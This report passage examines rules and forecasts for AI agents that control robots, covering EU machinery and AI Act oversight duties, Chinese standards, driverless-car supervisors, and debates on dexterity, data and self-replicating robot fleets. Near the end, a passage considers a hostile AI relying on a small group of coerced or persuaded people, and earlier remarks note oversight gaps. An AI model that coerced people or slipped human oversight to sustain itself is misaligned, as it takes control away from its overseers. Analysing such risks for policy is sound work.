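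The regulation requires emergency stops to work in every operating mode, so a stop that exists only as one of the agent's own tools would not be enough. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, but it may trigger protective movements, such as making a humanoid kneel. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk. A power failure must not cause a hazard, so the maker of a robot that would collapse when its battery failed would probably have to keep people away from it.

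Machine learning needs an extra check when it performs a safety function. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* explains that an outside body must assess self-evolving safety components. This requirement could apply to a learned system that detects people, but not necessarily to a learned policy for folding towels.

### The postponed AI Act duties

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for AI it classes as high-risk, including some AI that performs safety functions in machines. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

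The amendment also removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. Human oversight means designing a system so that a person can understand, override and stop it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

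The move may drop the AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment published by the European Union lists the provisions that the Commission must carry over, and this requirement is not among them. Unless the Commission or national law adds it, the AI rules for machinery will require robots to allow oversight but will not require the companies using them to appoint an overseer.

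European trade union officials object to the delay. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that makers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. Their concern is reasonable, though the Machinery Regulation will by then require some autonomous machines to keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year.

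### China's humanoid standards

China's market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots, including technical requirements for how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard has the prefix GB/T, which means it is recommended, so manufacturers can legally ignore it unless another rule or a contract refers to it.

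In August, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, covering areas such as testing, applications and safety governance. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft also calls for a unique identifier for humanoids and a common way to grade their abilities. Identifiers could help investigators trace a robot after an accident, but they would not show who or what had commanded it. Public comment on the draft closed on 23 September.

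### Remote operators of driverless vehicles

Road law is more specific about who must be available. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires technical supervision by a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. That person does not have to watch constantly, and if the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. The vehicle's owner must also have liability insurance for the supervisor.

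A 2024 California law has required since July 2026 that emergency workers be able to reach a remote human operator by voice from a driverless car. When officials send a message to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

Under these rules, a person handles the exceptions. A customer's AI agent could book a robotaxi without anyone approving the trip, but under the German law it could not act as the supervisor who approves an unusual manoeuvre. The German supervisor can also deactivate the car, whereas Waymo's ordinary assistants can only advise.

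Driverless services also need permission to operate, which regulators can withdraw, as California did for Waymo's freeway driving. A humanoid in a warehouse generally needs no comparable permit. European authorities can order an unsafe machine off the market, but they usually act after sales have begun.

| Rule | Status | Force | Could an agent choose the tasks? | Person required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
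| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Voluntary; buyers may demand it | Probably, in automatic mode | No named supervisor |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | None yet | Its scope does not address this | Not settled |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Law | Yes, within the robot's defined task | A supervisor for autonomous mobile machines, where relevant |
| EU AI Act duties for machinery | Due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | Law | No general ban | Someone must be able to oversee the system |
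| China's humanoid standards | Six approved in 2026; at least 100 proposed by 2028 | Perception standard is voluntary | No known ban | No known requirement |
| German autonomous driving law | In force since 2021 | Law | Yes, for ordinary trips | A natural person who can deactivate the vehicle |

### Companies and private owners

The rules could considerably slow unsupervised use at commercial sites. A European warehouse that buys an autonomous humanoid in 2027 will probably need a supervisory function and either a protected zone or a reliable way of detecting people. The lack of a published humanoid standard adds to the burden. If a maker follows a standard officially recognised under EU law, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but without one the maker has to demonstrate compliance another way. Many large buyers would probably keep a person on duty even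 where the law did not require it, because of the risk of injury claims and damage to their reputation.

The opposing view is that these rules mainly bind people who were already careful. A company could meet the EU requirement with one supervisor who oversees many robots and responds only to alerts. As with remote assistants, nobody would then have a reason to look into an errand that went smoothly. The European rules for supervisors concern safe movement, and a robot can move safely while carrying out a harmful errand.

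 The European rules for supervisors concern safe movement, and a robot can carry out a harmful errand while moving safely.

Private owners face even fewer limits. The Machinery Regulation protects consumers too, but its duties fall mainly on makers and sellers. It excludes many household appliances, and it is unclear whether that exclusion would apply to a humanoid sold for chores. Even if the regulation covers such a robot, the owner could be the supervisor and leave the alerts unread. The regulation also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, where most experiments with robot-use agents take place.

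An owner can also modify the robot after buying it. The regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" includes digital changes that the maker did not plan, if they create or increase a risk that requires new protective measures. Connecting an agent to a robot's motors could qualify, but an inspector is unlikely to learn of it in a private house. The law would usually matter only after an accident, when a court would have to decide whether the owner, the robot's maker or the software's provider was responsible.

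## Arguments and forecasts about agents acting through robots

Isola thinks agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot that somebody already owns. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any human labour. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty years and only 50% within fifty, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Isola and Lee could both be right, because agents could use existing robots while still depending on human labour.

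### Existing robots as tools for cloud models

Isola argues that most robot intelligence today runs on the robot, in a model customised for that type of machine, so adding AI takes a deliberate engineering project. A language model in the cloud isn't tuned to any one robot, and the servers and software that deliver it already exist. He therefore thinks such models could take over a car as easily as a factory arm, without new motors, sensors or onboard chips.

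He lists three earlier objections to giving language models full control of robots: the models were too slow, poor at spatial reasoning and weak at reasoning about cause and effect. The autumn results weaken the last two objections. 徐 describes a test in which Huazhe Xu's team at Tsinghua University split the bottom of a flower stem so that it would not fit into a vase. GPT-6 Astra pinched the split ends together and inserted the stem. After hitting a table, it inferred that the table was high and raised the hand.

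The objection about speed still stands. NVIDIA measured an average of 18.56 seconds for each decision when Astra chose the movements itself, so a job with 100 decisions would take about 31 minutes. In tests led by the Chinese company SenseTime, putting a pen in a pen holder took more than four hours and cost $55. A robot this slow and expensive isn't worth hiring today, though a faster model would reduce the delays, and Isola suspects they can be overcome.

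Astra did better in the SenseTime tests when it supervised a VLA. When Astra only set subgoals for the VLA to carry out, the pair succeeded 5.83% of the time. When Astra also reviewed four proposed actions before the robot moved, they succeeded 25.83% of the time, without any new training data. This supports Isola's view that better cloud models can improve a robot without changing it, although the robot still failed about three times out of four.

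His premise about hardware holds only for some robots. Most of the connected robots people own are vacuum cleaners and drones, which can look around a building but can't manipulate much. Many factory arms have no camera. Some makers allow outside control only on expensive versions, as Unitree does with its G1. Agents could therefore spread quickly through existing robots and still do mostly inspection and filming.

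Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic made a more limited claim in June 2026, after Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog. They wrote that "we are plausibly entering the early era of physical agentic AI," referring to off-the-shelf robots used for limited purposes. They saw the same pattern as in cybersecurity, where models first help people, then need help from people, and finally do most of the work alone. Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

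Opus 4.7's success was mostly in writing software, so it was weak evidence about handling objects. Astra's later success with robot arms is better evidence, because Astra looked at the result of each movement and corrected the next one, a skill Opus 4.7 lacked when it tried to push the ball. But the objects Astra handled stayed still while it thought.

### Why adoption could lag behind ability

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them. A model may do a task well in tests and still be too unreliable to sell. Organisations then have to reorganise their work around a new product, and they move most slowly where a mistake could hurt someone.

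Robots fit this argument well because some of their problems would remain even if a better language model came out next month. Waymo paused its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways that November, although its fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles. GXO, which rents humanoids from several makers, has not yet seen a clear financial return on them.

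Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, gave longer estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in the summer of 2026. He thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape the economy. His example for hardware is the self-driving car. He first saw one demonstrated in a 1987 talk, and they still make up a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

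Lee learned a similar lesson from his own failed forecast. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited Starship's delivery robots at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. Because the robots already worked, Lee suspects that maintenance costs, repair costs and thin profits held them back.

Some hardware, such as Ukraine's small drones, has spread much faster, and Brooks accepts that a war can speed up deployment. An agent could also avoid part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Companies used to need a separate engineering project for each robot and job, whereas Lima and colleagues moved their agent to a different robot in about a day. Proving that a robot is safe around people has not become quicker, though. Nobody requires such proof from an owner who connects an agent to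 a robot arm at home, so home use could spread before the robots are reliable.

### Touch and hands

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that the usable dexterity of robot hands "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that they may improve markedly over the decade. He also predicted that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems.

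Brooks gives his reasons in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, which is far more than any robot has.

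He therefore thinks companies that train robots on video are collecting the wrong data. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had learned to record each one and prepare the recordings for a network. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch. He also thinks robots may be learning the wrong thing, because a person follows a plan and uses touch to adjust it, while a typical robot policy maps each sensor reading straight to a movement.

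The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman still lit the match after losing touch in her fingertips, only more slowly. However, she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice, while a robot with a camera and a simple gripper has neither.

Household tests proposed by Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust AI, proved easier for robots than either of them expected. Holson posted 15 tasks in September 2025, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Brooks cited the list the same month to show how much robots could not do. Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half, but a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. He told Scientific American that he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing. The robot had no force sensing,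 but a camera on its wrist let it watch how the knife bent and the bread squashed.

Touch can still help. In a benchmark called UniVTAC, another Tsinghua team gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it the gripper's touch-sensor signals as pictures. 徐 reports that its average success rate rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%. For pulling out a key, the rate rose from 30% to 90%, because the pictures showed which way the key was jammed. Brooks was right that touch carries information that cameras miss, but a general model used that information without any training on the task, which weakens his claim that learning has to wait for a well-developed way of recording touch.

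It is too early to judge Brooks's forecast for 2036. The touch sensors on a gripper are far cruder than a fingertip, and Astra failed at the bottle cap and usually at the puzzle piece. Brooks wrote this before Astra's release, so he may since have changed his mind. He founded Robust AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same customers as humanoid makers. The autumn results do not affect his warning about walking robots, because a more intelligent planner does not reduce the force of a heavy robot's fall.

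### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots lack training data more than anything else. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, compared robots with language models. In the abstract of a talk at NYU, he explained that the figure comes from converting the words and images used to train large models into time. The number is easy to reproduce roughly. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training data of the largest models at tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. If a token is three quarters of a word and someone reads 240 words a minute without stopping, 15 trillion tokens would take:

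15 trillion × 0.75 / (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 89,000 years

Figure's collection of human recordings, Index, was growing by about 35 minutes every second in September 2026, or 2,100 years of recordings per year. At that rate, Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of recordings. If the rate doubled every year, it would need about five, so the gap, measured in years of recordings, could close in the early 2030s.

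Hours are a questionable measure, because hours of different data are not equally useful. Index shows people moving but doesn't include the forces they applied or a robot's joint positions. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses the shortage of real interaction data for robots, especially for handling objects. Figure's test in unfamiliar homes suggests that recordings of people can replace some of that data.

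Astra raises a harder question for Goldberg about whether a robot needs that much robot data. A model that has already learned from text and images what a cup is and where to hold it may need robot data mainly to learn about contact and force. Playground suspects that the newest general models trained on some robot data, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

Goldberg wants companies to use conventional programming to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data from them while they earn money. Amazon does something similar when it retrains Vulcan on the robot's own picks. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics and would benefit if customers agreed with him, but the method doesn't depend on his company.

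The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's view with that of Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who expect large-scale training to give humanoids the skills of surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. In the November 2025 podcast *Solving Robotics’ Hardest Problems*, Goldberg discussed why personal use of humanoids may be decades away. According to Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, he still presented the 100,000-year data gap at a robotics conference in mid-2026 and described both data and engineering as part of the answer.

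### Robots that build and maintain robots

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how growth could become very fast. A country can build factories quickly, but it can't quickly produce more adult workers. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining and building power plants, factories would produce their own workers, which would then build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, so at that stage agents would still act in the physical world through people.

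Whether a robot workforce grows depends on how fast robots build robots and how long they last:

yearly growth = new robots built per robot per year − 1 / lifetime in years

Suppose each robot's work adds half a robot a year, counting all the mining, parts and power that go into it. If the robots last five years, as Agility assumes for Digit, the fleet grows by 30% a year. If they last one year, the fleet shrinks by half a year after year. Nobody knows the real rate at which robots would build more robots, because people still do most of the work in the supply chain. Denain and Rivière left robots building robots out of their production estimates.

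Lee mainly doubts that robots will be durable enough. A robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week would not pay for itself, however well it moved. He also expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with people, because a cheap fixed robot can do 95% to 99% of a job while a worker carries the parts to it. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by a lack of intelligence than by their bodies. The progress in 2026 supports her view, since new software got much more out of cheap arms and simple grippers, but it provides little evidence about how long the machines last.

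The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the textbooks and machines intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

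Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, as Cotra says, and she considers the number of people that AI still needs more useful for policy. Her guess for today is tens of millions. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a hostile AI could rely on a small group that it had coerced or persuaded. For robot repair alone, the number follows from simple arithmetic:

people needed = robots × weekly hours of human help per robot / 40

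Ten million robots that each need an hour of help a week would occupy 250,000 full-time workers. A staff of 1,000 could give each robot only about 14 seconds of help a week. Lee adds that a few thousand people in one place could not do all the work because it is scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have grown roughly as he described, but most of the robots went to shows, research and data collection. He also said he would watch cost and ease of repair, but there is little evidence on these. Figure retired the model it used at BMW after one pilot, and makers don't publish how long their robots run between breakdowns.

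### Dated forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters have become more optimistic about cheap robots. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* covers robots that can learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave it a 74% chance, up from 45% in October 2025. Those conditions don't require the robot to be reliable. An online prediction market on whether a robot will do household chores to a high level of reliability before 2030, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, stood at 49% in December 2025.

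Another forecast is well above what shipment estimates imply. On Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which covers robots for domestic tasks, 23 forecasters estimated 3.47 million sales before 2031. If shipments grow steadily to the 510,000 that IDC expects in 2030, about 1.2 million humanoids of every kind will have shipped by the end of that year. Reaching 3.47 million would take something like the surge in demand that Epoch AI modelled. Epoch AI opened its own set of robotics questions with Metaculus in April 2026.

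Brooks mocked an even bolder claim by the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who said humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | A deployed robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks counted it as correct in mid-2026 |
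| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026; costly product no earlier than 2030 | Open |
| Holson, September 2025 | Robots do the hardest of his 15 tasks | A year to a year and a half | Too slow for most: 11 of 15 done in about three months |
| Holson, mid-2026 | Useful home robots | At least six years, down from at least 15 | Open |
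| Wang Xingxing of Unitree, October 2026 | Robots tidy a room on instruction | End of 2026 at the earliest, or 2027 | Figure's robots managed such chores 56% of the time |
| Jia Peng, a Chinese robotics founder, September 2026 | General models make robots productive, as coding agents did for programmers | Three to five years | Open |

Brooks's record is good, but many of his forecasts are only that something will not happen before a certain year. Such a forecast can fail only if the event comes early, so it doesn't indicate whether the event will come five years after that date or fifty. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had shown a robot finding its way around a typical home, and that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets. A few weeks later, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes. Those were not film sets, but the robots did only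 three chores and did not have to cope with stairs or a family walking around.

Holson's forecast, by contrast, was too pessimistic. It was about demonstrations, the part of robotics that has sped up most. He is more cautious about products, noting that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but he could not buy a ride until 2024. He thinks the robot that passed his tests could still fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

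Researchers disagree about what Astra changed. In an informal poll of more than 100 researchers at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in autumn 2026, about a third agreed that robotics research was over. The largest group saw large models as tools, according to an investor whom 徐 quotes. The poll took place weeks after a surprising release, so it is probably more a measure of mood than a forecast.

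### Disagreements about facts and about thresholds

Tests could settle some of these disputes. Brooks and Holson could compare robots with and without touch sensors on the same hundred household jobs. Lee and Cotra could track whether the number of hours a robot works before it needs a person doubles every year or hardly changes. Goldberg's gap would matter less if general models kept improving at contact tasks while training on little robot data.

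Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because different goals require different numbers of robots and levels of reliability. To move one package, an agent needs one suitable robot, and a success rate of 80% may be enough if it can try again. Brooks's forecast about human hands matters little in that case, because a suction cup may do the job. A warehouse operator replacing its night shift needs a success rate well above 99% and someone to hold responsible if a pallet falls. Replacing human labour across an economy would take many millions of robots. For AI to do without people, those robots would also have to repair one another and keep the power on.

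Isola's claim is about the first of these cases, and evidence that humanoids are scarce or clumsy does little to refute it. A video of Astra painting a bridge is almost no evidence for or against Lee's figure of fifty years. Cotra's count of the people AI still needs would link the two cases, because it would fall gradually as robots took over particular jobs. She has called for a detailed survey of who and what keeps AI running, from mines to chip factories to power plants.
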